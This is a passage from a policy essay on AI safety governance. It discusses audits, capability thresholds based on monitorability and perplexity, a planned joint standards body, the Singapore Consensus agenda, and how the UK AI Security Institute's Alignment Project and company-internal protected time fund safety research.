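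Even a compulsory audit needs a standard. If auditors only check a company against its own published policy, they can confirm that it followed the policy without asking whether the policy was the right one. Disclosure laws have a similar weakness, because a company that can comply by describing what it already does has little reason to begin new research. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice.

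Both companies now want stronger rules. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's request for mandatory national requirements based on what a model can do. Amodei had asked mainly for disclosure in 2025, but in June 2026 he argued that disclosure was no longer enough because Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models could threaten finance and critical infrastructure.

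Shared thresholds might do more for research than a general duty to hold audits. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a plan that would require every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed a given capability level. The first threshold would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. Every company near the threshold would then need research on keeping models monitorable, and none would fall behind its rivals by waiting for the results.

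OpenAI wants to set the levels partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

*perplexity = e^(−average log-probability of each actual next token)*

A perplexity of 4 means the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens, so a lower figure is better. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing the threshold, unless the other tests detected the improvement. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, and the plan doesn't settle how it would be enforced.

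According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Like the institute that nuclear operators founded after Three Mile Island, it could spread good practice among competitors, but it could also base its standards on what its founders already know how to do.

A broader group has already drawn up a research agenda, *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). It combines research proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other published agendas, with revisions based on comments from a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including AI company employees, academics and government officials. Its priorities include precise, repeatable measurements of risk and ways for auditors to examine a model without exposing it to theft. The nuclear comparison points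 to the first priority, and the disputes over access point to the second. The agenda does not itself provide funding for this research.

### Money and time from outside the product line

The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, companies and charities. It offers grants of up to £1 million, with computing time for some projects. It invites people from fields such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science, many of whom AI companies would not think of hiring. The project can fund work that has no customers or product deadline, including research on alternatives to current methods, which companies have mostly neglected.

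£15 million is small for the size of the problem. If a researcher costs £150,000 a year, it pays for 100 researchers for one year, little more than a quarter of the safety staff that Parmy Olson counted at four companies. OpenAI added $7.5 million in February 2026 to support independent alignment research through the project, and left AISI to choose the grants through its existing process. That is better than a company choosing which outsiders to fund, although researchers who hope for more of the company's money may still avoid offending it.

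A government funder also has its own priorities, which can change quickly. AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when ministers renamed it, directed it towards crime and national security, and said it would not focus on bias. Companies had already left most research on bias to universities. A government that sets the questions can therefore neglect the same topics as companies, for reasons unrelated to profit.

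Grant holders usually lack access to unreleased models and training records, so they can't check whether an answer holds for the newest models. Funders could negotiate this access as well as provide money, so that a university researcher could test a prediction inside a company and then return to a job the company doesn't control.

Researchers with protected time inside a company, by contrast, already have the models and can follow a strange result before anyone knows what it is good for, as Lindsey's team did for a month or two and Bell's physicists did for much longer. Protected time relieves deadline pressure, but the company still decides whom to hire and which fields to enter. It can also take the time back without telling anyone. Outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised.

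An embedded evaluator could check such a promise fairly easily, since computing hours are easier to measure than the quality of a safety argument. The company would have to say in advance what counts as exploratory safety research, or managers could meet the target by relabelling work they already needed for the next product.
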